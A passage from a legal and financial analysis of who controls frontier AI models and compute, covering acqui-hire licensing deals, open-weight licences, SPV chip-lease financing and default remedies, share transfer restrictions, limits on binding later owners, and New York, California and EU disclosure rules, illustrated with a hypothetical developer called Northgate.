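|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | $650 million | Co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of about 70 staff | The company, its models and its chatbot Pi, under a new chief executive |
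| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Co-founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and about 30 researchers | The chatbot business and most of the staff |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Chief executive Varun Mohan, co-founder Douglas Chen, and about 40 staff | The product, the brand and about 250 staff |
| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $20 billion | Founder Jonathan Ross, president Sunny Madra and other staff | The company and its cloud service, under its former finance chief |

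Groq, which is unrelated to Musk's Grok, designs chips that run trained models. Its licence to Nvidia therefore covered hardware designs rather than model weights, but the deal's structure was otherwise similar.

The companies left behind still owned their technology but had lost many of the people who could improve it. Inflection turned from its consumer chatbot to selling AI to businesses. Character.AI began to rely more on other developers' open models instead of training its own from scratch.

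Within three days, Cognition, another maker of AI coding tools, bought Windsurf, including its product, brand and intellectual property. Google kept its non-exclusive licence, so a much larger competitor could also use the technology Cognition had bought. Anthropic soon restored Windsurf's full access to Claude, now that OpenAI was no longer the likely owner.

Merger rules help explain the structure. US law requires companies to notify the authorities before large purchases of shares or assets. Officials have long treated some exclusive licences as asset purchases, but non-exclusive licences and hiring generally require no notice.

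European authorities treated Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger despite its legal form. In September 2024 the CMA decided that Inflection's team and its know-how, together with the licence, amounted to a business that Microsoft had acquired. It cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to reduce competition much. Germany's competition office also considered the deal a merger, but lacked jurisdiction because Inflection did little business in Germany. The European Commission took a similar view, but dropped the case after the EU's highest court limited the Commission's power to review mergers that fall below national thresholds.

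American authorities have been slower to take a position. The Federal Trade Commission reportedly began examining the Inflection deal in 2024, and the Justice Department reportedly began examining the Character.AI deal in 2025. In January 2026, shortly after the Groq deal, the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency would look at whether companies were using such arrangements to avoid merger review.

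Companies that make these deals can argue that employees are free to change jobs and that the original firm remains in business. That defence is stronger for Character.AI, which kept most of its staff, than for Inflection, which lost most of them. An authority would have trouble reversing such a deal. It could cancel the licence, but it couldn't order the engineers to return, and they would remember much of what they had built.

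Northgate's trust would face the same difficulty. A rival could offer jobs to Northgate's researchers and ask the board for a non-exclusive licence to the weights. The directors whom the trust elected could refuse the licence, but they couldn't stop the researchers from resigning. In California, a contract that barred staff from joining a competitor would generally be void. If the board agreed to the licence, shareholders probably wouldn't get the vote required for a sale of substantially all the assets, since Northgate would still own everything it had before. To block such a deal, a trust needs a veto over licences as well as sales.

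### Open-weight licences

Some developers let anyone download their model weights under a standard licence. The terms vary widely. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that originated in open-source software. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 under its own licence.

Apache 2.0 lets people use, change and sell the model for any purpose. Anyone who passes the model on must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark changed files. The copyright permission is perpetual and irrevocable. A user who sues over patents in the model can lose the patent permission, but the developer has no general right to end the licence.

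The Llama 3.1 licence also permits free commercial use, with more conditions. Users must follow Meta's acceptable use policy. If they distribute the model or a product that contains it, they must display "Built with Llama", and the name of any derived model they distribute must begin with "Llama". A company needs separate permission from Meta if its products, including those of its affiliates, had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released. If a user breaks the terms, Meta may terminate the licence, and the user must then stop using the model and delete it.

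The 700 million test is based on the number of users on the release date, so a start-up that qualified in 2024 doesn't obviously lose its licence if a company above the limit later buys its shares. The buyer would take a risk if it then used the model in its own products, because it would need its own licence. In an asset sale, the start-up couldn't pass its licence on, because Meta made it non-transferable. Most buyers could download the model and accept the terms themselves, but a buyer above the limit would have to ask Meta for a licence.

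Both licences require anyone who redistributes the weights to include the terms, but it is less certain that the terms bind the next holder. A person who clicks to accept the licence has probably made a contract, while someone who gets the file from a friend may not have agreed to anything. With software, the developer can normally rely on copyright even where there is no contract. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that breaking the conditions of an open-source licence can infringe copyright. If copyright doesn't protect weights, the developer can't use that rule against someone who breaks the conditions without having agreed to them.

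A company that bought Meta or OpenAI would inherit the developer's rights, but it couldn't revoke these licences simply because it disagreed with the decision to publish. Neither licence allows termination without a breach or a lawsuit by the user. The new owner could remove the official download, stop fixing faults, and publish later models on stricter terms or not at all. People who already had the weights could keep using them, and under Apache 2.0 could keep sharing them with new users. A short licence such as MIT doesn't say whether it is revocable, so revocation is more open to dispute.

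Recalling a model would fail in practice even if a licence allowed it. In February 2023, Meta released the first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied and agreed not to use it commercially. Within about a week, somebody leaked the weights through a file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but the copies kept circulating and people built new models from them.

If a developer ended a model's licence today, a cloud company that openly sells access to the model would probably comply, because it has a reputation and assets to lose. Someone running the model on a private computer could ignore the notice, and the developer might never learn that the copy existed.

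## Leases and loans that decide who controls data centres and chips

Serving a frontier model to millions of people takes tens of thousands of chips in a data centre. Developers rent most of those chips, often from companies that borrowed to buy them. A developer that owns its model can therefore lose access to the chips needed to run it if it misses a rent payment or if the company it rents from misses a loan payment.

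### Who can stop a cluster

A cluster is a large group of chips that work together on one job. Six different parties may have a claim on it.

| Party | What it holds | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Landowner | The site and perhaps the building | Access to the building, usually after an eviction case |
| Power supplier | The electricity contract | The whole site, if bills go unpaid |
| Operator | The keys, cooling and network | Any rack, within minutes |
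| Chip owner | Title to the chips | The tenant's right to use them, after a default |
| Lender | A security interest in the chips and the rent | The chip owner's hold on both, after a default |
| Tenant | The right to use the chips | Its own work, and the rent that everyone else relies on |

The data centre's operator can act fastest, whether or not it has the right to. If it cut off a tenant that had paid its rent, it would owe damages, but the tenant's customers would already have lost service. One company can also fill several of these roles. SpaceX, for example, owns the chips it rents to Anthropic and runs the buildings that house them.

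### Colocation, chip leases and cloud contracts

In **colocation**, a customer installs chips in someone else's building and pays for space, power and cooling. The customer may own the chips or lease them from a third company. If the customer has a dispute with the building's operator, it can in principle move the chips, though it needs another site with enough power.

A **chip lease** gives the customer the right to use particular chips for a fixed period, while the lessor keeps title. The lessor has no general right to give those chips to another customer before the period ends.

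Under a **cloud contract**, a provider sells computing capacity, often by the hour. The provider normally chooses the machines and keeps administrative control of them. If the provider stops supplying the capacity, the customer can sue for breach of contract but has no right to take the chips.

Anthropic uses all three. Anthropic Direct, its programme to depend less on cloud companies, combines chip leases with colocation. Outside partners supply the land, power and operations, and Anthropic leases the chips, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. Anthropic could change operators and keep its chips if the lessor agreed. But if a building were late and the lease made no allowance for delays, Anthropic could owe rent on chips it had nowhere to install.

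### How an SPV buys chips with borrowed money

Chip leases on this scale usually depend on an SPV. The typical deal has six steps:

1. A developer agrees to lease chips for several years, with little or no right to cancel.
2. Investors set up an SPV and put in a small part of the price.
3. Lenders provide the rest, relying mainly on the developer's promise to pay rent.
4. The SPV buys the chips, takes title and has them delivered to a data centre.
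5. The SPV pledges the chips and the rent to the lenders, and its owners often pledge their shares in it too. The lenders file a public notice of their claim on the chips, which generally puts them ahead of later creditors.
6. The developer pays its rent into an account that the lenders control. Interest and loan repayments come out first, and the SPV's owners get what is left.

Once the SPV has repaid the loan, it owns the chips free of debt and can sell them or lease them again, though by then they are several years old.

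The largest such deal for Anthropic came in October 2026, when Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley announced $63 billion of financing for a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) that would buy Broadcom equipment. About $43.5 billion is first-lien debt, which the SPV must repay before any other, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). Blackstone committed to second-lien debt, which has the next claim on the same chips.

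Broadcom guarantees part of the chips' value. If Anthropic defaults and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the amount outstanding, Broadcom will pay the difference, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. If $40 billion were outstanding and the chips sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion, bringing the total to $29 billion. That would repay the first-lien lenders if they still held 69% of the debt, as they did at the start, but most of the second-lien debt would go unpaid.

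Broadcom gave a similar guarantee, of up to $29 billion, in June's $35 billion deal. Forkast's *Anthropic SPVs stack $71 billion in chip lease debt in 60 days* points out that this effectively gives the deal's senior notes Broadcom's credit rating rather than Anthropic's. Since Broadcom would bear much of the loss, lenders have less reason to be patient with a struggling tenant, and Broadcom has more reason to rescue the tenant or find another.

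Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion towards its lease payments on Broadcom's chips. The loan would be in notes that can convert into Anthropic shares. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the interest rate rises from 9% to 13% and the notes may convert at 85% of the market price, which would give Broadcom more shares for the same debt.

Anthropic warned investors that some defaults could make much of its lease debt due at once and also limit its use of Broadcom's loan to pay that debt, according to Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*.

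### Hyperion and CoreWeave

Meta used a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) to finance its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. The data centre belongs to a joint venture in which the investment firm Blue Owl holds 80% and Meta 20%. Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Seal $30 Billion Private Capital Deal for AI* (2025) reported that Morgan Stanley arranged over $27 billion of debt and about $2.5 billion of equity. The money covers buildings, power and cooling, but not chips. Although Meta is the minority owner, it operates the site and decides what runs there.

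Meta agreed to lease the campus for four years at first, with options to extend. *Study*, by the investment blogger findvalue23, describes five possible four-year lease periods, starting in June 2029. Big technology companies typically lease data centres for at least ten years, according to Bisnow, and four years of rent could not repay debt on this scale. To reassure lenders, Meta promised to make a payment, up to a fixed cap, if it left within the first 16 years of operation and the campus had fallen in value. Meta also covers construction costs above 105% of the budget.

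Compute Law Blog's *Distressed AI data centers and bankruptcy* puts the cap on Meta's guarantee at up to $28 billion and warns that bondholders could lose heavily if Meta left in 2033. But a guarantee of that size would cover roughly the whole debt. The bondholders' risk seems greater after the guarantee ends, or if Meta could argue that the guarantee's conditions hadn't been met.

CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, borrows against its chips and its customers' contracts. In March 2026 it arranged an $8.5 billion loan secured by computing hardware and one customer contract. Moody's rated the loan A3, which Latham & Watkins (2026) calls the first investment-grade rating for a loan of this kind. Interest on the floating-rate part is 2.25 percentage points above a benchmark rate, and the loan matures in March 2032, according to Converge Digest's *CoreWeave Secures $8.5B for AI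 Cloud Expansion*.

In August CoreWeave borrowed another $2.6 billion at 5.5 points above the benchmark. The loan lasts about five years, but the customer contracts backing it average three. The lenders therefore bear the risk that customers leave and CoreWeave can't rent out the chips on similar terms, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). The extra 3.25 points would cost CoreWeave about $85 million a year on the full amount. Shorter contracts probably explain part of the difference, but the customers' credit ratings also matter.

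A loan's lenders can change. For example, investors can trade CoreWeave's $3.1 billion loan of May 2026 on the secondary market, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $3.1 Billion Loan Facility* (2026). A fund that wanted influence over a cluster could buy enough of such a loan to help decide what happens after a default. Borrowers often negotiate a list of competitors who may not buy their debt, but a developer that rents the chips usually has no say in that list.

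### What happens after a default

The contract defines what counts as a default. A missed payment always does, and a broken promise about insurance or maintenance may too. Some chip loans also let the lender demand more collateral or early repayment when the chips lose value, according to Compute Law Blog. Under such a term, a borrower that has made every payment on time could still default because the price of used chips fell.

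If Northgate stops paying rent, the SPV can end the lease and take back its chips, and the lenders can act against the SPV once it defaults on the loan. Their rights come from their contracts and from Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on secured lending that every US state has adopted. The process usually runs as follows:

- **Notice.** The lenders tell the SPV about the default. The loan agreement may give it a few days or weeks to put things right, after which the lenders can demand the whole debt.
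- **Step-in.** A lender with step-in rights can take over the SPV's side of the lease and hosting contracts, or appoint another company to do so. These rights come from agreements that the lender signs in advance with the tenant and the operator.
- **Rent.** The lenders can instruct any tenant still using the chips to pay them directly.
- **Repossession.** Article 9 lets a lender take the chips without a court order if it can do so without a breach of the peace. It can also disable them where they stand. Either way, a lender can't force its way into a guarded data centre, so it needs the operator's cooperation or a court order.
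- **Resale.** The lender can sell or lease the chips, and every part of the process must be commercially reasonable. It must normally notify the borrower first, and ten days' notice is generally enough between businesses. The borrower can stop the sale by paying the full debt and the lender's costs. Any surplus goes to junior creditors and then the SPV.

A bankruptcy filing by the SPV would freeze most of these steps.

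The lenders can often enforce the loan without seizing the chips. If the SPV's owners have pledged their shares, the lenders can take or sell those shares, and the SPV keeps its chips, lease and hosting contract under new owners.

Northgate is better protected if it has paid its rent and the SPV defaults for another reason. Under the Code, a customer that leases goods in the ordinary course of business takes its lease free of any security interest that the lessor created. Someone might argue that a one-off lease from an SPV isn't ordinary business, so Northgate should ask for a non-disturbance agreement, in which the lenders promise not to interfere with the lease as long as Northgate pays its rent.

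Under the Code, a lease is a secured loan, whatever the parties call it, if the tenant can't cancel it and it lasts at least as long as the goods' remaining economic life. Operators commonly spread the cost of AI chips over six years in their accounts, but Compute Law Blog cites estimates of their economic life between two and four years. If those estimates are right, a court might treat a non-cancellable five-year chip lease as a secured loan. The tenant would then have a right to any surplus from a resale, and the supposed lessor would have to follow Article 9's rules.

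### Why lenders usually want a new tenant

Northgate's SPV bought its 100,000 chips for $4.0 billion, using $1.2 billion from its owners and a $2.8 billion loan. It must repay $700 million of the loan each year for four years, plus interest. Northgate defaults after one year, when the SPV still owes $2.1 billion.

If the chips have lost 35% of their value, they are worth $2.6 billion, and selling them at that price would repay the lenders with $500 million left over. If they have lost 50%, they are worth $2.0 billion, and the lenders would be $100 million short. A sale would repay the lenders in full as long as the chips have lost no more than 47.5% of their value.

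Few sellers could get the full market price for 100,000 used chips sold at once. In the 35% case, a 20% discount would reduce the proceeds to $2.08 billion, slightly less than the debt. The lenders would also have to pay to remove, test and ship the chips, which would earn nothing in the meantime.

The lenders could instead find a new tenant. If the loan carries 8% interest, the SPV needs $868 million in the second year to repay $700 million of the loan and pay $168 million in interest. The chips can provide 876 million chip-hours a year, so rent of about $1 per chip-hour would cover this if the tenant also paid for power and hosting. The lenders could recover all their money this way even if the chips had lost half their value, provided somebody kept renting them for three more years.

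A developer is most likely to default when demand for AI is weak, which is also when new tenants are hardest to find. Compute Law Blog reports that rents for Nvidia's H100 fell by 70% to 90% from their 2023 peak. In 2026, by contrast, Anthropic's customers wanted more than its chips could supply. According to UA.News, Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA told Fortune that Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) carry a higher re-leasing risk than Nvidia's chips because fewer customers can use them.

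The lenders might well replace Northgate with one of its competitors, although export rules limit which countries' firms they can choose. Copies of Northgate's weights could remain on the cluster's drives, so the hosting contract should let Northgate wipe those drives before anyone else gets access.

### How much compute Anthropic rents from rivals

Four of Anthropic's suppliers also develop or sell competing models. The amounts below come from Tom's Hardware and are minimum payments, except SpaceXAI's, which is a spending ceiling.

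| Supplier | Other relationship | Commitment | How Anthropic can leave early |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Develops Grok | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in early 2027 |
| Google | Investor; develops Gemini | At least $114.5 billion, to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | Investor; develops its own models | At least $110 billion, to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
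| Microsoft | Investor; licenses OpenAI's models | At least $44.9 billion, to May 2033 | For a similar breach, or for capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |

These four contracts total about $390 billion, roughly half of the $782–807 billion for the deals named in the prospectus. The true share is probably higher, because Anthropic has reserved another $125–150 billion of TPU capacity from Google and others. Anthropic reported total commitments of about $900.9 billion in a later filing on 10 November, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*.

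Leasing chips from Broadcom makes Anthropic less dependent on Google's cloud, but the chips are still TPUs. The Broadcom leases, the Google contract and the reserved capacity total at least $400 billion, so just over half of the named commitments involve chips that Google helped design.

Amazon's influence over Anthropic comes from contracts and money rather than votes. Amazon has no seat or observer on Anthropic's board, according to Mint's *Explained*. But it has promised up to $15 billion of financing in instalments that depend on Anthropic reaching certain levels of computing capacity. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports that Anthropic told investors the interests of Amazon, Google and Microsoft "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

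Among rivals that lease out compute, SpaceX has the clearest contractual way to take it back. Musk said SpaceX wanted to be able to reclaim the capacity if its own needs grew, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*. Using that right would be expensive, because Anthropic reportedly provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Anthropic and Google together now provide more than half (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*).

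### Takeovers and suspension

Someone who bought Anthropic in a share sale would take on its commitments of about $900 billion. Press reports on the prospectus focus on price and termination, so outsiders can't easily tell which suppliers have change-of-control clauses that would let them object to a new owner.

In an asset sale, the buyer could take Claude's weights without the commitments, but would then need its own compute. To take over a contract, it would probably need the supplier's consent. Amazon's standard customer agreement, for example, forbids customers from assigning it without permission but lets Amazon assign it in a merger or a sale of substantially all its assets. Anthropic will have negotiated its own terms, which may differ. If those terms let suppliers refuse, Amazon, Google and Microsoft could each make it much harder for a competitor to buy Claude as a working business.

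A contract that neither side can cancel may still allow the supplier to suspend service. Amazon's standard agreement allows suspension if a customer hasn't paid or uses the service in a way that creates a security risk. A supplier can suspend service immediately, but a dispute over whether it had the right to suspend may take months. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its compute could be "curtailed, repriced, or terminated" by suppliers.

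A long contract is worth much more to a developer if it limits any suspension of service to the workload that caused the problem, requires advance notice except in an emergency, and guarantees access to the weights during the suspension.

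## Restrictions and duties that bind a later owner

A developer can choose its first buyer carefully but has much less say over who buys next. Contracts bind only the people who agree to them, so a restriction outlasts the first sale only if a legal rule attaches it to the asset. Delaware has such a rule for shares, but courts have mostly refused to create one for chips and other goods.

### Shares that need permission to move

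Section 202 of Delaware's corporation law lets a company limit who may own its stock. It can do so through its charter, its bylaws (the company's internal rules) or an agreement with stockholders. Delaware Code's *Stock Transfers* permits a restriction that does any of the following:

- gives the company or other stockholders the first chance to buy the shares
- requires the company's consent to a sale or to the particular buyer
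- caps the amount of stock that one person or group may own
- forces a holder to sell some shares
- bars named people or classes of people, unless the choice is "manifestly unreasonable".

Suppose an early employee agrees to sell 10,000 Northgate shares to a hedge fund for $40 each. If the shares carry a right of first refusal, she must first offer them to Northgate, usually on the same terms, and give it a reasonable time to answer. Northgate can buy the shares for $400,000 and keep the fund out, or let the sale go ahead. A consent requirement is stronger because it lets Northgate block the sale without buying the shares.

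Such a restriction binds a later owner if the company printed it conspicuously on the share certificate or, for shares without certificates, included it in the notice it sends to holders. Otherwise it binds only an owner who actually knew about it. A restriction adopted after the company issued the shares binds those shares only if their holder agreed to it or voted for it.

In *Henry v. Phixios* (2017), a company tried to revoke a stockholder's shares under restrictions he hadn't known about when he received the shares. The court held that the restrictions didn't bind him and that he could inspect the company's books, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Chancery Court Issues Opinion Offering Rare Interpretation Of Stock Transfer Restriction* (2017).

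While it was still private, Anthropic (2026) warned investors that its bylaws restricted transfers of its common and preferred stock, and that any transfer without the board's approval was void. A buyer in such a transfer would have no stockholder rights and would have to try to recover the money from the seller. Anthropic also refused to let special purpose vehicles (SPVs) buy its stock. It first published the warning in February, and by May the warning named eight trading platforms, including Hiive and Forge, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026). Both platforms replied that they handled only transfers the issuer had approved.

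The rule is easiest to enforce against a buyer who wants to appear on the company's register. Some SPVs instead sign a contract with an authorised holder, who keeps the shares and promises to pass on the gains. Axios considered such deals nearly impossible for a company to police, and expected little enforcement because lawsuits over small investors could have delayed the listing. These deals matter less for control of the company than for the people who paid for them, because the authorised holder still casts the votes.

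Public trading would be impossible if Anthropic's board had to approve every sale. After the listing, temporary lock-ups restricted some sales instead. The Tech Portal reported that most existing holders agreed not to sell for up to 180 days, and that the co-founders and anyone with more than 0.5% agreed to up to 365 days, although holders could sell about 3.6 billion shares earlier.

Delaware also restricts some buyers after their purchase. Under section 203, someone who acquires 15% of a listed company's votes without the board's prior approval generally can't merge with the company for three years. During that time, they also generally can't buy, lease or take a pledge of assets worth 10% or more of the company's total value, which would usually include a developer's best model. The ban doesn't apply if the buyer got at least 85% of the voting stock in the same transaction, and the board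 and holders of two-thirds of the other votes can together waive it later. A company can also opt out. If section 203 applies to Anthropic, a fund with 30% of the Class A shares would have 14.97% of the general vote, just under the 15% threshold.

### Why conditions don't follow goods

Someone who buys a chip outright can normally resell it to anyone the export rules allow. Judges have long resisted restraints on alienation, meaning conditions that stop owners from selling what they own. The English jurist Edward Coke wrote in 1628 that a seller's restriction on resale was void because it was "against Trade and Traffique", and the US Supreme Court still quotes him.

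Land is the main exception. A landowner can sell a field on condition that nobody builds on it, and the condition, called a servitude, can bind every later owner. *The New Servitudes* (Van Houweling, 2008) traces how courts came to treat goods differently. An English court applied the land rule to movable property in 1858, but later judges retreated from that position. In *Taddy v. Sterious* (1904), a tobacco maker set minimum prices in notices on its boxes and sued a retailer that had bought from a wholesaler and charged less. The retailer won even though it knew about the condition. Four years later, the US Supreme Court refused to enforce a notice printed in a book that forbade shops to sell the book for under a dollar.

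Van Houweling traces this hostility to restrictions on later owners partly to the effort of finding and understanding the terms. Goods are usually cheap and change hands quickly, and no general register lists the conditions attached to them. Restrictions can also outlive their purpose or harm people who never agreed to them, for instance by keeping prices high.

The argument that buyers may not know about restrictions is weak for AI hardware, because anyone buying a $4 billion cluster hires lawyers and searches the public filings for lenders' claims. The danger that conditions become obsolete is more serious, since a rule written for this year's models may make no sense in three years. Harm to outsiders could be a reason for or against enforcing conditions on later owners. For example, a condition that chips must never run a model without safeguards would restrict trade but might also protect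 the public.

In *Personal Property Servitudes Revisited*, Klerman and Bechtold argue that courts should allow servitudes on goods, with registries and new technology to warn later buyers. The proposed registry of chip serial numbers could provide that warning. Some American courts already allow something close to this by treating the restriction as a contract. Tamko, a roofing company, prints terms on its shingle wrappers that purport to bind homeowners who never dealt with it, and it has repeatedly won cases based on those terms. Chip makers might try the same approach, but the traditional rule against such restrictions remains.

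### What Lexmark lost when it sold

Patents once seemed to offer a way around the rule, because a manufacturer could sell a patented machine with conditions attached and sue for infringement if a later owner ignored them, even without a contract. The Supreme Court ended this practice in a dispute over toner cartridges.

The printer maker Lexmark sold some cartridges at about 20% off to customers who agreed to use them once and return them only to Lexmark. It fitted these cartridges with a microchip that blocked refilling. Other companies bought the empty cartridges, defeated the microchip, refilled them and sold them for less than new ones. Lexmark sued several of these companies, including Impression Products, for infringing its patents.

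In *Impression Products v. Lexmark International*, Roberts (2017) wrote for the Court that a sale exhausts the seller's patent rights in the item, however clearly the seller has stated its conditions. Lexmark could still enforce its contracts against its own customers, but it had no contract with Impression. The Court held that Lexmark's patent rights were also exhausted in cartridges it had sold abroad. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented on foreign sales, reasoning that they take place outside the US patent system.

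A chip designer that sells its processors is in Lexmark's position. If it made customers promise never to train a model above a certain size, it could sue a customer who broke the promise, but it couldn't enforce its patents against a company that bought the chips second-hand.

Copyright has a similar rule, which lets the owner of a lawfully made copy resell it. Even if copyright protected model weights, this rule would be of little use to someone who bought them. In *Capitol Records v. ReDigi* (2018), a federal appeals court held that the rule doesn't cover sending a music file to a new owner, because that makes another copy. A buyer might be able to resell a hard drive with the weights on it, but not email the weights to a new owner.

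### Why a seller who wants control keeps title

The Court in *Lexmark* left restrictions in licences enforceable under patent law. According to SCOTUSblog, it reasoned that a licence raises fewer concerns about restraints on alienation than a sale does. A patent owner can therefore license some uses and withhold others.

A limit on use in a patent licence can also bind the licensee's customers. In *General Talking Pictures v. Western Electric* (1938), a manufacturer licensed to make patented amplifiers only for radios sold some for use in cinemas to a company that knew of the restriction. The Supreme Court held that the buyer had infringed the patents too, because the manufacturer couldn't pass on rights that its licence didn't include.

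If a developer licenses its weights for medical use only and the licensee passes them to a cyberattack firm, the developer still owns the trade secret and can sue the firm if it had reason to know of the limit. A developer that sells the secret outright loses that claim, because only the owner can sue under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act.

For chips, the equivalent of a licence is a lease, because a lessee can't sell what it doesn't own. For years Google went further and let outside customers use its TPUs only through its own cloud, so they had no chips to resell. A manufacturer that does sell its hardware can still license the software the hardware needs. In 2017 Nvidia changed the licence for its GeForce graphics card drivers to forbid most uses in data centres. A second-hand buyer owns the card free of conditions but has to accept Nvidia's terms to install the official driver.

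A developer that keeps title gets rent or fees instead of the full value at once, and it has to monitor its licensees. Courts also look beyond what a deal is called. In *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), an appeals court asked whether the software company had called the deal a licence, significantly restricted transfer and imposed notable limits on use. A perpetual "licence" with few limits, paid for in one sum, might therefore count as a sale.

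### How long a trust can hold on

A trust can avoid the problem of later owners by never selling. Anthropic's trust can keep its one Class T share for as long as the trust exists, so the permitted length of a trust limits how long this approach can work.

English judges limited how long people could control property through a trust after they died. Under the traditional rule against perpetuities, every interest in a trust had to become certain within 21 years of the death of somebody alive when the trust began. A purpose trust has no human beneficiary whose death could start the 21-year period, so courts that allowed such trusts often limited them to 21 years. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most US states have adopted in some form, sets the same limit for most non-charitable purpose trusts. Charitable trusts can last forever.

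States that wanted to attract wealthy families' trusts have relaxed these limits. South Dakota abolished its rule against perpetuities in 1983, and Nevada allows trusts to last 365 years. In 1995 Delaware abolished the limit for personal property held in trust but kept a 110-year limit for land. Shares are personal property, so a Delaware purpose trust can hold them indefinitely. In 2019 Oregon created a "stewardship trust" specifically for owning businesses, also with no time limit.

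California still limits non-charitable purpose trusts to 21 years. If Anthropic had set up its trust there in 2023, the trust would have had to end by 2044. Delaware law doesn't impose that deadline, but it also doesn't protect the trust from the stockholders who can change it.

### New York's disclosure statement

Legislation can impose duties on people who never signed a contract, and New York has one of the few AI rules directly triggered by the sale of a model. From 1 January 2027, N.Y. General Business Law's *Large frontier developer disclosure* forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model is transferred or the reported information materially changes.

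An asset sale of the weights transfers ownership of the model, while a share sale leaves the model with the developer. But a share sale may materially change the information the developer must list about its own owners. A privately held developer must list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of the company or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer need only list owners of at least 50%.

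Anthropic went public six weeks before the rule takes effect. Amazon and Google each hold roughly 14–15% of its stock and would have been on the list if Anthropic had stayed private, but now neither has to appear. The section doesn't define "interest", so lawyers could argue over whether Founder LLC, which has 50.1% of the votes but no economic stake, belongs on the list. The Long-Term Benefit Trust presumably doesn't. OpenAI is still private and would have to name at least its Foundation and Microsoft.

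The filing informs the state but doesn't give it a veto over the sale. The state can, after a hearing, fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file. It can also charge the developer any unpaid share of the regulator's costs. A year's delay would cost $365,000 in fines, less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer.

The definitions in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* leave a bigger gap, because a company that buys finished weights and only runs them may not have to file at all. The Act defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, which such a company has not done. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The penalty clause applies to "any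 person" operating a "large frontier model" without a required statement, but the Act's definitions don't include "large frontier model."

The position is less clear if the buyer fine-tunes the model. The Act counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This could mean that a buyer that makes a small adjustment has trained a model above the threshold, or, more narrowly, that the buyer must have used 10^26 operations itself. The broader reading fits better with a rule that requires a new filing when a model is sold, and the regulator could settle the question when it writes its rules.

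### California and the European Union

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer in nearly the same words as New York's law, so it is similarly unclear how it applies to a buyer of weights. It does not require an ownership filing, as New York does. In a share sale, both states' duties stay with the company and may increase. A developer with $200 million in revenue would probably count as a large developer if a company with $2 billion in revenue bought it, because affiliates' revenue is included.

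Article 25 of the EU AI Act puts more weight on what the later holder does. It covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A company takes on the legal duties of the system's provider if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, though a contract can allocate the duties differently
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards
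- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must cooperate with the new provider and share the information it needs. This duty does not apply if the original provider had clearly said that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

Article 25 doesn't cover the separate duties on providers of general-purpose models such as GPT or Claude. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Few buyers would fine-tune on that scale. A buyer that only relabels a model also fits the Act's definition of a provider poorly, because a provider develops a model or has it developed. Regulators might well treat the buyer as a provider anyway.

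### Old debts and old promises

A company keeps its debts and lawsuits after a share sale, but a buyer of assets generally doesn't take on the seller's liabilities. American courts recognise four traditional exceptions:

- The buyer agreed to take them on, in words or by its conduct.
- The deal was a merger in all but name.
- The buyer is just the seller carrying on under a new name.
- The parties used the sale to cheat the seller's creditors.

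California and a few other states extend a buyer's liability further for defective products. In *Ray v. Alad* (1977), a company bought a ladder maker's business and kept making the same ladders under the same name, while the original company dissolved. The court allowed a man who fell from one of the original company's ladders to sue the buyer. A company that bought a chatbot and ran it under its existing brand would be in a fairly similar position if courts treat the chatbot as a product, which is still unsettled.

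Voluntary safety commitments are weaker than debts because usually no one has a legal right to enforce them. Sixteen AI companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, but a buyer of one company's weights has not agreed to them. After a share sale, the company that made the commitments is still the same company, but its new owners can choose directors who drop them.

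Some statutes make it harder for a new owner to quietly drop a company's promises. New York requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A new owner of the company therefore has to follow the existing framework until the owner changes it. The owner can weaken the framework if the new version still covers the required subjects and the owner publishes the changes and the reasons for them within 30 days. The law might not cover a buyer of the model weights alone. If it did, that buyer would write its own framework.

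### Northgate's weights, sold twice

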